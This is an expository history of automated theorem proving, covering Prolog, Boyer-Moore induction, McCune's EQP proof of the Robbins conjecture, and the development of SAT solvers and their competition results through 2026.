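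PLANNER's searches could also take exponential time, because when a procedure failed, the program automatically returned to the last choice and tried the next alternative. Gerald Sussman and Drew McDermott, also at MIT, criticised this automatic backtracking in 1972 and designed another language, CONNIVER, that gave programmers more control. McCarthy complained that the mistaken belief that any knowledge would fit into PLANNER had led to published predictions about what computers would soon achieve.

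Woody Bledsoe at the University of Texas made the case from mathematics. In 1972 he, Robert Boyer and William Henneman described a program that proved theorems about limits in elementary calculus. Suppose that f(x) approaches L and g(x) approaches K. To show that f(x)·g(x) approaches L·K, one has to make the difference between them smaller than any given ε. Their "limit heuristic" had the program rewrite the difference so that it contained a quantity already known to become small:

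f(x)·g(x) − L·K = g(x)·(f(x) − L) + L·(g(x) − K)

The program then set three easier goals: to show that, in absolute value, g(x) stays below some bound M, f(x) − L is less than ε/(2M), and the last term is less than ε/2. A resolution prover that had only the axioms for inequalities would have to find this rearrangement among a vast number of others. However, the heuristic does not help in group theory, and someone who already knew how limit proofs work had to invent it. Bledsoe and his colleagues also wrote that existing provers, including resolution provers, could adopt their techniques. Their results are therefore evidence against searching without knowledge of the subject, but not against resolution as an inference rule.

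### Logic and control

Robert Kowalski and Patrick Hayes, who had both worked on resolution at Edinburgh, replied that the critics had confused logic with the way a program uses it. Logic determines what follows from a set of clauses but not which step to take next, so a programmer can specify the order of steps separately. Hayes argued in 1973 that computation is controlled deduction, and Kowalski later summed this up in the equation "algorithm = logic + control".

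Suppose a program has a list of 1,000 people with two parents each, and a rule that z is a grandparent of x if some y is a parent of x and z is a parent of y. To find one person's grandparents, the program can start with the first condition and look up that person's two parents, then their four parents. If it starts with the second condition, it goes through all 2,000 pairs of child and parent and checks whether the child in each pair is a parent of that person. Both orders give the same answers, but the first takes fewer steps. The second is better for finding someone's grandchildren.

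The same approach could accommodate expert knowledge. Brown (1975) distinguished two ways to build this knowledge into a resolution procedure, as a filter on the deductions the program may make and as a strategy for choosing the next one.

The reply works as a defence of logic, since nothing in PLANNER's advice contradicts a clause. Accepting it also means conceding much of the criticism, because it abandons the goal of a single prover that handles every subject with one search method. Someone still had to work out how to control the search in each domain, and showing that this control could be written down did not make it easier to find.

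### Where the effort went

Logic programming developed directly from this reply. In 1972 Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel in Marseille created the programming language Prolog, drawing on work with Kowalski. A Prolog program consists of clauses with at most one statement that is not negated, such as "B if A₁ and A₂". The computer treats this as a procedure for solving B by solving A₁ and then A₂. It tries the clauses in the order the programmer wrote them.

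Prolog is fast because it gives up completeness. Suppose a program contains the rule "x is married to y if y is married to x", followed by the fact that a is married to b. When asked whether b is married to a, Prolog applies the rule endlessly and never reaches the fact. Most versions also skip the check that stops unification from replacing a variable with an expression containing it, so they can occasionally give a wrong answer. Programmers accepted these risks because they could choose the order of the clauses.

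Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began work at Edinburgh on a prover for the properties of recursive functions, which resolution handled badly. Proofs about such functions usually need induction. Each use of induction in effect adds a new axiom, which the prover has to choose from infinitely many.

Their program took its choice from the definitions. For example, app(x, y) joins two lists. If x is empty, the result is y, and otherwise it is the first item of x followed by app(rest of x, y). To prove that app(app(x, y), z) = app(x, app(y, z)), the program proceeds roughly as follows:

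1. It tries to simplify both sides with the definition, but cannot finish without knowing whether x is empty.
2. Since app works through its first argument, it chooses induction on x.
3. If x is empty, both sides simplify to app(y, z).
4. If x is an item h followed by a list t, the left side becomes h followed by app(app(t, y), z), and the right side becomes h followed by app(t, app(y, z)). These are equal by the induction hypothesis.

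In their 1979 book, Boyer and Moore reported machine proofs that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and that a simple compiler works correctly. For results of this size, an expert user had to find a suitable series of lemmas and submit them in order. The program could often find the details of a proof without help, and it used each proved lemma to simplify later problems.

Other systems relied on the user still more. N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project in Eindhoven, begun in 1967, had people write complete mathematical proofs in a formal language for a computer to check. Robin Milner's LCF, built at Stanford in 1972 and developed further at Edinburgh, let users direct a proof with commands while the program ensured every step followed the rules. These designs avoided most of the search growth because a person chose the proof steps.

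The Argonne group continued with general-purpose automatic provers. Bonacina recounts that they built the set of support strategy into AURA and its successors, including Otter. They also developed special rules for equations, which most algebra problems require.

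## The Robbins conjecture, 1933 to 1997

In October 1996 an Argonne program called EQP ("equational prover") settled a question about Boolean algebra that Herbert Robbins had raised in the 1930s. William McCune, who had joined the Argonne group in 1984, wrote the program. Its success depended on thirty years of research into reasoning with equations, and on a student's discovery in the early 1980s that proving a much weaker statement than the Huntington equation would be enough to settle the question.

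### Two equations for Boolean algebra

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, writes x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations:

- Commutativity: the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so x + y = y + x.
- Associativity: the placing of brackets in a sum makes no difference, so (x + y) + z = x + (y + z).
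- The Huntington equation: n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

"x and y" can be written as n(n(x) + n(y)), so "and" needs no separate symbol. The Huntington equation therefore means that x is equivalent to "(x and not y) or (x and y)".

Shortly afterwards Robbins, who according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation* was Huntington's student, conjectured that a simpler equation could take the place of Huntington's:

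n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x (the Robbins equation)

The Robbins equation has four negations, one fewer than the Huntington equation. It says that x is equivalent to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is also a law of Boolean algebra. A Robbins algebra is any set with operations + and n that obey commutativity, associativity and the Robbins equation, so every Boolean algebra is a Robbins algebra. The open question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, that is, whether the Huntington equation follows from those three axioms.

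A proof may not use any familiar property of "or" and "not" unless it first derives that property from the three equations. If double negations cancel, so that n(n(x)) = x, the rest is easy. Bramhe and Pathak (2020), in *Automated Theorem Proving and the Robbins Conjecture*, give this derivation:

1. n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x). This is the Robbins equation with n(x) in place of x.
2. n(n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)))) = n(n(x)). Apply n to both sides.
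3. n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x. Cancel the double negation on each side. This is the Huntington equation.

Line 1 holds in every Robbins algebra. It states that n(H) = n(x), where H is the left-hand side of the Huntington equation. In a finite algebra, this implies that H = x. By the Robbins equation, every element is the negation of some element, and in a finite set this is possible only if n never takes two different elements to the same one. Every finite Robbins algebra is therefore Boolean. A counterexample to the conjecture would have had to be infinite, so no search through finite algebras could have found one.

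Neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof or a counterexample. Alfred Tarski, who had proved elementary geometry decidable, took up the problem and included it in a book. He also gave it to students, colleagues and visitors, but none of them solved it.

### Replacing equals with equals

Resolution has no built-in rules for equality. It cannot refute even the statement that c is not equal to c unless the user adds an axiom that everything equals itself. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, lists the other axioms it needs: equality must be symmetric and transitive, and every function and relation needs an axiom that allows equals to replace equals. With these axioms, resolution is complete for problems about equality, but it is too inefficient for the Robbins problem.

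Between 1965 and 1969 the Argonne group developed a rule that makes the replacement directly. Paramodulation unifies one side of an equation with a term inside another formula, and then puts the other side in that term's place. For example, a prover can apply the Robbins equation to a copy of itself:

1. Write the copy with new variables: n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))) = u.
2. The original equation, n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, contains the term n(y). This unifies with the left-hand side of the copy if y is n(u + v) + n(u + n(v)).
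3. Make that substitution throughout the original and replace n(y) with u. The result is n(n(x + n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))) + n(x + u)) = x.

With the equality axioms, the prover would have had to work outwards from n(y) through four enclosing operations, one at a time, to reach the same equation.

A variable unifies with anything, so a prover that also replaced variables could apply the rule almost everywhere. Researchers disagree about who showed that a prover can omit these replacements and remain complete. Hurd credits a 1975 theorem by Brand. *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)* (Bonacina and Stickel, 2013) treats the question as unsettled until 1986, when Jieh Hsiang and Michaël Rusinowitch proved completeness for a more restricted form of the rule.

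Even so, paramodulation produces many equations, and they tend to get longer. The Robbins equation has 13 symbols, and the one derived from it above has 21. The Argonne group therefore also used equations to simplify expressions, a technique they called demodulation. Whenever an expression of the form n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) appears, the prover replaces it with x and discards the longer version.

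Simplification has to end, but the equation x + y = y + x would turn a + b into b + a and back forever. Early Argonne provers limited the number of replacements. According to McCune's *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* (1997), EQP usually simplified with an equation only if one side had more symbols than the other and no variable occurred more often on the shorter side, so that every replacement shortened the formula. Without the condition on variables, a rule that turned n(n(n(x))) into x + x would lengthen any formula in which x stood for a long expression.

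### Completion

Donald Knuth and his student Peter Bendix worked out a more systematic use of simplification while the Argonne group was developing paramodulation. Their method, Knuth–Bendix completion, turns each equation into a rule for replacing the larger side with the smaller, then looks for expressions that two rules would simplify differently. In group theory, three of the rules are:

- e·x becomes x
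- inv(x)·x becomes e
- (x·y)·z becomes x·(y·z)

Two of these rules apply to (inv(x)·x)·z. One turns it into e·z, which simplifies to z, and the other turns it into inv(x)·(x·z). Since the two results must be equal, the procedure adds a rule that rewrites inv(x)·(x·z) as z.

For the group axioms, completion stops with a finite set of rules that reduces any two equal expressions to the same form. One can then decide whether an equation holds in all groups by simplifying both sides and comparing them, so the rules give a decision procedure. For some other sets of axioms, completion goes on adding rules forever. In 1981 Gérard Huet proved that even then it is a semi-decision procedure for equations, as long as it never produces an equation that it cannot turn into a rule.

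Commutativity is such an equation, since neither side is larger. In the late 1980s two groups independently devised versions of completion that keep these equations without giving them a direction. According to Bonacina and Stickel, McCune saw the value of this research earlier than others at Argonne, where some had thought the theory nearly finished. In 1988 he released Otter, a prover for all of first-order logic with equality, which combined this research with the Argonne strategies.

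### Building in commutativity and associativity

Otter could treat commutativity and associativity as ordinary axioms, but they create much duplication. There are 1,680 ways to order and bracket a sum of five different terms, and a prover may derive the same fact in many of these forms.

EQP stored each sum in a single standard form and took the two laws into account during unification. For example, ordinary unification fails on f(x) + c + h(x) and h(c) + c + f(y) because the first terms begin with different functions. Associative-commutative unification can match the terms in any order, so it finds the solution x = y = c. Mark Stickel published an algorithm for this in 1981. His proof that it always stops did not cover every case. According to *Certified AC Unification Algorithm*, Fages found and repaired the flaw almost a decade after Stickel introduced the algorithm.

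Ordinary unification gives one most general answer, but the associative-commutative kind can give an enormous number. Hurd's example is the pair x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which has 1,044,569 unifiers. The number comes from the ways of sharing out the terms. Whatever is part of x occurs three times on the left, so its three copies have to go to y, z, u and v on the right. There are 20 ways to distribute them:

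- All three copies go to one variable (4 ways).
- Two copies go to one variable and one to another (12 ways).
- Three variables get one copy each (4 ways).

A unifier can use any selection of these 20 patterns, with a new variable for each, as long as y, z, u and v are each assigned at least one of the new variables. Of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, selections, 4,007 leave at least one of y, z, u and v without a value.

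EQP could restrict itself to the simplest unifiers. In this example, these are the selections where removing any pattern would leave a variable empty, and there are only 139. One of these unifiers gives one a to each of y, z and u, and three b's to v. Then x is a + b, and both sides add up to three a's and three b's.

The restriction makes the search incomplete, because every proof of a theorem might need one of the discarded unifiers. McCune concedes this in his Encyclopedia of Mathematics article but describes the restriction as valuable in practice.

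EQP had another restriction, "basic" paramodulation, that does preserve completeness. Under it, the prover cannot make replacements inside a term that entered an equation through a substitution. In the 21-symbol equation above, n(u + v) + n(u + n(v)) was substituted for y, so the prover would make no replacements inside it. Any such replacement would be redundant, since the prover could have made it before the substitution.

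### Winker's conditions

Steve Winker, a student visiting Argonne, learned of the Robbins problem in 1979 from his adviser, J. Berman. Larry Wos suggested that Winker look for properties of Boolean algebras sufficient to make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Researchers could then try to derive one of these properties from the Robbins equation instead of deriving the Huntington equation directly.

Winker found many conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. The Argonne provers easily showed that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if double negations cancel, or if it has an element 0 that changes nothing when added. Lusk and Wos later offered several of these results as tests for provers in *Benchmark Problems in Which Equality Plays the Major Role*, and rated the difficulty of each while the main problem was still open. The table adds the first machine proofs of the harder ones.

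| Property assumed in addition to the three equations | Difficulty for a prover, according to Lusk and Wos | Machine proof that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0 = x for every x | Simple | Earlier Argonne provers |
| x + x = x for every x | Moderate | Earlier Argonne provers |
| c + c = c for some c | Hard | Otter, by 1992 |
| C + D = C for some C and D | Never proved in a single run unaided | 1992 |
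| n(C + D) = n(C) for some C and D | Never proved in a single run unaided | EQP, February 1996 |

The last three properties are progressively weaker. If c + c = c, then C and D can both be c. If C + D = C, then the negations of the two sides are also equal. A weaker property should be easier to derive from the Robbins equation, but it makes the remaining step to the Huntington equation harder.

Winker carried out that remaining step by hand for the last two properties in the early 1980s but did not publish the proofs until 1990 and 1992. McCune notes that Winker drew on insight from prover searches. Both conditions are weak. The equation C + D = C has to hold for only one pair of elements C and D, and in a Boolean algebra it holds for any C when D is 0. The equation n(C + D) = n(C) requires only that C + D and C have the same negation.

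Machine proofs of the same results came more than a decade after Winker's proofs by hand. Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* gives EQP's times on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. The proof of C + D = C took 1,902 seconds, or about half an hour, and the proof of n(C + D) = n(C) took 608,688 seconds, or just over seven days. Bonacina and Stickel report that the first successful run for the second result, in February 1996, took 12.5 days on a slower machine with a 486 processor.

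His proofs showed that all Robbins algebras are Boolean if each one contains elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). They left open whether such elements always exist.

### Fourteen searches

McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the denial of Winker's second condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y. The program then combined equations until it produced one that contradicted the denial.

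He had to choose how it would search. The successful run used the following settings:

- EQP used only the simplest associative-commutative unifiers.
- It used basic paramodulation.
- It discarded every equation with more than 70 symbols. For Winker's two lemmas, McCune had set the limits at 30 and 34.
- At each step it chose a pair of equations to combine, alternating between the shortest available pair and the one that had waited longest, much as Otter did with single clauses.

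The size limit, like the restriction on unifiers, gave up completeness.

McCune varied these settings over fourteen searches, which each lasted several days and together used about five weeks of processor time. He started the successful run on 2 October and it produced a proof on 10 October, according to the New York Times report that Burkhead (1996) quoted in *breakthrough in AI*, a post to an internet mailing list. The run took about eight days on an RS/6000 and used about 30 megabytes of memory. Beeson adds in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the program was running in the background and nobody noticed it had finished until a day later.

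In a 1997 paper, McCune called the solution automatic in the sense that the user did not know it, but he wrote that finding it was not "a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (reprinted in Marciszewski 1997, *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*). The user ran the program, studied its output, adjusted the settings and ran it again, aiming for what McCune called a well-behaved search. Several of the searches succeeded.

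McCune controlled which equations EQP would consider, and that determined whether it could find the proof. He never gave the program a step of the proof or an intermediate equation to look for, apart from Winker's condition. His help therefore differed from the help SAM V got from the mathematician at its display.

Later searches relied less on Winker's results. The web page for McCune's journal article, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, lists a single search in which EQP proved that every Robbins algebra satisfies both C + D = C, for some C and D, and the Huntington equation. The article no longer needed the lemma about n(C + D) = n(C), which a machine had taken a week to prove. EQP could thus have solved the problem without any of Winker's results. It is less clear whether McCune would have found the right settings without them, because the first proof had already shown him what kind of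 search could work.

The running time also depended on the order of the search. In 1997 Maria Paola Bonacina presented Peers-mcd, which divided the search among copies of EQP running on several computers. In some of the Robbins proofs, the speed-up was greater than the number of computers. Splitting the work cannot achieve this by itself, so the divided search must have derived fewer useless equations before reaching the necessary ones.

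### Checking the proof

The eight-day search produced a proof that Beeson describes as only fifteen lines long. By contrast, the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a program to check 1,476 separate cases, which no person could easily repeat. The shorter proof can still be hard to follow, because an associative-commutative step may rearrange several sums at once, and the reader has to reconstruct how.

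McCune wrote that proofs found by programs "are always questionable", since a mistake in a prover could produce a false proof. He wanted a second program, simple enough for people to inspect, to check every step. EQP could not write out its proofs in enough detail for this, so he used them to guide Otter to a proof of the same theorem. Otter treated commutativity and associativity as axioms, so every rearrangement appeared as a separate step. The checker then verified Otter's proof. McCune checked Winker's lemmas in the same way, because the solution depended on them.

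People also went through the proof by hand, and others entered it into proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) gives a version for Mizar, and *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Doty, 2010) gives one for Isabelle. In 2002 Robert Veroff published a single Otter derivation of the Huntington equation. On his page *Robbins Algebra*, he describes it as the first, to the best of his knowledge, that was not a sequence of separate proofs. Because so many independent checks agree, a possible error in EQP is no longer a serious reason to doubt the theorem.

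### Reception

The New York Times reported the proof on its front page on 10 December 1996, under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". The article claimed that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Robbins, who was 81, told the paper he was glad he had lived long enough to see it. McCune was more restrained, and suggested thinking of a computer as "just another colleague, one that is sometimes helpful, but often not".

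The article had described the conjectures that computers had proved before as easy. McCune's group at Argonne National Laboratory replied in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* that many of those proofs were quite difficult. Lusk and Wos had already given the example of new equations, found by McCune with Otter's help, from which all the laws of commutative groups follow. One of them is ((x·y)·z)·inv(x·z) = y, where x·y is the product and inv(x) is the inverse. Such results drew little attention outside the field, partly because no famous logician had tried and failed to obtain them. The group also acknowledged that the Robbins theorem had a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, but no practical ones that it knew of.

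Burkhead, who had corresponded with the Argonne group, placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics and mathematical logic. He pointed out that a theorem about Boolean algebra is different from one about complex analysis, and that the program had not produced the conjecture. In *brute-force vs. intuition* (1996), Bill Dubuque reposted an old message about chess and mathematics to an online discussion group and wrote that the new proof gave him no reason to add to it.

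Some mathematicians wondered whether people had tried hard enough to prove the conjecture. Beeson answered that Tarski had studied the problem and that none of the would-be critics could find a proof. This shows that the problem was not easy, but not how much effort had gone into it. The problem was open for sixty years, and nobody knows how many of those years anyone spent working on it.

McCune's encyclopedia article reports that mathematicians and logicians studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained "little insight into the nature of the problem". Every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. B. I. Dahn published a simplified version for human readers in the *Journal of Algebra* in 1998, and Grabowski drew on it for his formal proof. A later article, *The Robbins problem*, argued that people can fill in and understand the computer's proof, and translated Boolean algebra into a different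 notation to help them do so. These revisions made each step easier to follow but did not provide an independent reason why the theorem should be true.

### How hard the problem was

The theorems in *Principia* that Wang's programs proved all belonged to decidable fragments, and Whitehead and Russell had already proved them. In 1996, by contrast, nobody had a decision procedure for the Robbins equations, and no method can decide, for every finite set of equations, whether another equation follows from it. Nobody knew whether the conjecture had a proof, either. If it had been false, EQP would never have found one, and the thirteen other searches would have looked much the same as they did. Even a run that exhausted all its equations would not have shown that the conjecture was false, because the search was restricted.

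An equation holds in every Boolean algebra exactly when it holds for the two values true and false, so a truth table can test it. EQP's proof showed that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, so the same test now decides every equation about Robbins algebras. The table for the Huntington equation has four rows, but before EQP's proof it could not establish that the equation holds in every Robbins algebra.

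In other respects the problem suited a machine unusually well. Its axioms fit on three lines and involve only two operations. Every statement is an equation, so EQP needed no induction and no rules for "or" between statements. The only earlier results it needed were Winker's lemmas, and even those eventually proved unnecessary. The main obstacle was the number of ways to combine a few long expressions, which a program can explore systematically for days. McCune had also designed EQP for this kind of search. Bonacina and Stickel describe the Robbins conjecture as its specific goal, and the manual described the program as "not really meant for wide and general use".

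EQP showed that a prover could find a proof that capable mathematicians had missed, which Beeson takes to be what Simon's early prediction required. Even for the equations it was built to handle, a user had to find workable settings for each hard problem. The program accepted only equations and denials of equations, so a user could not directly enter the theorem about limits that Bledsoe's program had proved in 1972.

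## Solvers for decidable problems, 1954 to 2026

EQP searched a domain with no known decision procedure, but other programs work in decidable domains. The first of these ran in 1954, two years before the Logic Theorist. Martin Davis wrote it for the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, using Presburger's decision procedure for addition. Davis reports in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that the program did not perform very well and that its greatest success was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

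### Addition and doubly exponential time

Presburger's procedure removes the quantifiers from a statement one at a time until only a calculation is left. "x is even" means ∃u (x = u + u), so Davis's theorem says that if ∃u (x = u + u) and ∃v (y = v + v), then ∃w (x + y = w + w), for all x and y. In outline, the procedure deals with it as follows:

1. Replace each "there is" with a condition on remainders. For example, ∃u (x = u + u) becomes "x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2".
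2. The truth of the statement now depends only on the remainders of x and y, so four combinations cover all the whole numbers.
3. The premise holds only if both remainders are 0, and then x + y also leaves remainder 0. The theorem is therefore true.

In longer statements, removing one quantifier can replace a single condition with many, so the procedure must remove the next quantifier from a longer formula.

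Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no other procedure can avoid this kind of growth. There is a constant c such that, for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some statement of length n takes more than 2<sup>2<sup>cn</sup></sup> steps. If c were 1/10, every ten extra symbols would square this bound. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, for any complete set of easily recognised axioms, so even a program that always guessed the right next step would need that long to write some proofs down.

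Davis blamed his program's poor performance on the complexity of Presburger's procedure, but the computer's memory of about a thousand words was probably a more immediate problem. The complexity theorem concerns only the hardest statements of each length, and only when that length is large, so it does not imply that short, ordinary statements about addition are difficult.

### Cook's theorem and the pigeonhole principle

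Truth tables for propositional calculus grow exponentially, but nobody has proved that every method must take exponential time. Research on this question usually concerns satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. A program that solves this problem is called a SAT solver. To prove a theorem, the user gives the solver the theorem's negation. If no assignment makes the negation true, the theorem is a tautology.

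In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that SAT is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the length of the input). Timetabling is one such problem, because checking a finished timetable for clashes is easy. Cook described the run of a checking program by a formula, much as Turing had done in first-order logic. Propositional calculus is enough for this because the number of steps has a limit. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for all such problems, which is why computer scientists call SAT NP-complete. Leonid Levin proved the same result independently. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

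Armin Haken proved in 1985 that one particular method, resolution, does need exponentially long proofs. His example was the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. For pigeons a, b and c and two holes, let a₁ mean that pigeon a is in hole 1. The clauses are:

- a₁ ∨ a₂, b₁ ∨ b₂ and c₁ ∨ c₂. Every pigeon is in a hole.
- ¬a₁ ∨ ¬b₁, ¬a₁ ∨ ¬c₁ and ¬b₁ ∨ ¬c₁, and the same three clauses for hole 2. No two pigeons share a hole.

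If a₁ is true, then b₁ and c₁ are false, so b₂ and c₂ are both true, which breaks a clause for hole 2. The same argument with the holes swapped rules out a₂, so the nine clauses cannot all be true.

With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 letters and 561 clauses. A person can refute it by noticing that 11 is greater than 10. Checking cases one at a time would mean going through 3,628,800 ways to put the first ten pigeons into separate holes, each of which leaves the eleventh without one. Resolution can deal with many of these cases together, but Haken showed that its shortest refutation still grows exponentially with the number of holes.

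Other methods avoid the difficulty. Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has short proofs if a prover may also introduce new letters as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. The program then has to find useful abbreviations, which is much like finding a lemma.

### Backtracking and clause learning

Most SAT solvers descend from the program that Davis, Logemann and Loveland published in 1962. It assigns a value to one variable (a step called splitting), works out which other values this forces, and returns to the last choice when a clause becomes false. *The Early History of Automated Deduction* records that the splitting rule was already in an unpublished 1958 report by Davis and Putnam for the US National Security Agency.

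The following formula shows what the method does well and where it wastes time:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e
2. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e
3. ¬a ∨ d ∨ e
4. ¬a ∨ d ∨ ¬e
5. b ∨ c
6. ¬b ∨ ¬c
7. a ∨ b

Suppose the program chooses values for a, b and d in that order and tries "true" first. With a and b true, clause 6 makes c false. With d true, clause 1 then requires e to be true, and clause 2 requires it to be false. The program changes d to false, but clauses 3 and 4 conflict in the same way. It goes back and sets b to false, although b had nothing to do with either conflict, and meets the same two conflicts again before it changes a to false. Clause 7 then makes b true, clause 6 makes c false, and all seven clauses are true whatever d and e are.

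The search ran into four conflicts when two would have been enough. If the program had made choices for 20 unrelated pairs like b and c before reaching d, it would have run into about two million conflicts.

GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented in 1996, avoids this repetition by recording the reason for each conflict as a new clause. On the same formula, this method works as follows:

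1. The first conflict comes from clauses 1 and 2. Resolving them on e gives ¬a ∨ ¬d, which the program adds to the formula.
2. The new clause does not contain b or c, so the program undoes its choice of b and returns to the point where only a has a value. The new clause makes d false.
3. Clauses 3 and 4 now conflict. Resolving them gives ¬a ∨ d, and resolving this with ¬a ∨ ¬d gives ¬a.
4. The program makes a false for the rest of the search and finds the solution as before.

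It met only two conflicts, and would have met only two even with 20 unrelated pairs. Clause learning uses Robinson's rule without variables, so the learned clauses form a resolution proof when the formula is contradictory. Haken's theorem therefore also applies to clause-learning solvers, unless they add another kind of reasoning.

Chaff (2001) made each step much faster. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its literals are false, so Chaff watched just two literals in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them became false. It also gave priority to letters that had appeared in recent conflicts. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect on bounded model checking, which tests whether a circuit or program can go wrong within a fixed number of steps. The formulas had tens of thousands of letters and clauses, and the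 new solvers were up to a hundred times faster on them than any other approach.

### What the competitions measure

Regular SAT competitions began in 2002. Their results are hard to compare from year to year because both the problems and the computers change. To make comparison easier, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) repaired old solvers for *The SAT Museum* and ran them and newer ones on the same machines, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The table gives some results from the accompanying slides, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*.

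| Solver | Solved of 300 problems from 2011 | Solved of 400 problems from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 version | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat, 2005 | 153 | 135 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 203 | 205 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 245 | 284 |

Faster hardware cannot explain these differences. Developers test new solvers on old competition problems, which could favour recent solvers on the 2011 set, but none of the solvers in the table could have been tuned on the 2022 problems. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers.

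An earlier experiment compared old solvers on new computers with new solvers on old computers. Fichte and colleagues cite it as evidence that better algorithms matter more than better hardware. Biere and colleagues call the experiment bogus because it counted wrong answers from old solvers as successes, but correcting that error makes the new algorithms look even better.

The table gives the number of problems but not their size. The solver that won a first competition in 1992 originally could not read a formula with more than 1,000 letters. By the 2020s, solvers could settle some industrial formulas with millions of letters in a few seconds. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the same solvers can fail on formulas with a few hundred letters.

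*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-core solver solved 327 of 400 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The organisers had listed 62 of the problems as having no known answer, so the sample was deliberately difficult.

For 2026, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe that won the parallel contest, gives these figures:

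| Contest in 2026 | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The drop from 327 to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse, because SAtRes does not give the total number of problems and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives a planned range of 300 to 600. The cloud contest allowed five times as much total computing per problem as the parallel one. Its winner solved one more problem, but more processors mainly made solving faster.

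The 2026 winners of the main and parallel contests both used Satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries. In the pigeonhole problem, for example, swapping any two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged, so a solver that detects this symmetry can examine one arrangement instead of many. Adding this technique, which resolution lacks, lets solvers handle a problem known to be hard.

### Open questions in mathematics

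SAT solvers have also settled open questions in mathematics, including the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be in the same group. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Let x₃ mean that 3 is in the first group, and x₄ and x₅ likewise. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses, x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅. The complete formula for 7,825 had 18,944 such clauses, which simplification reduced to 14,672.

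Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem by cube-and-conquer, which uses two kinds of solver. A lookahead solver tried out assignments to find those that simplified the formula most, and used them to split the problem into a million cases. It then split each case further, into billions in all, and a clause-learning solver solved them. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

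No person can read such a proof, but a program can check it one clause at a time. To check the learned clause ¬a ∨ ¬d in the earlier example, the checker assumes that a and d are both true. Clause 1 then forces e to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the new clause must follow from the others. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified program checked a reconstructed 175-terabyte version of the Pythagorean proof. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as the new search. It confirmed that the formula is contradictory, but not that the formula correctly represents the question about triples.

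The fifth Schur number was harder to find. The kth Schur number is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with k colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. The second Schur number is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

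In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) proved that the answer for five colours is 160. A solver can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Showing that none exists for 161 took over 14 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The proof filled more than two petabytes, about ten times as much as the Pythagorean triples proof, and checking it took another 36 years of processor time.

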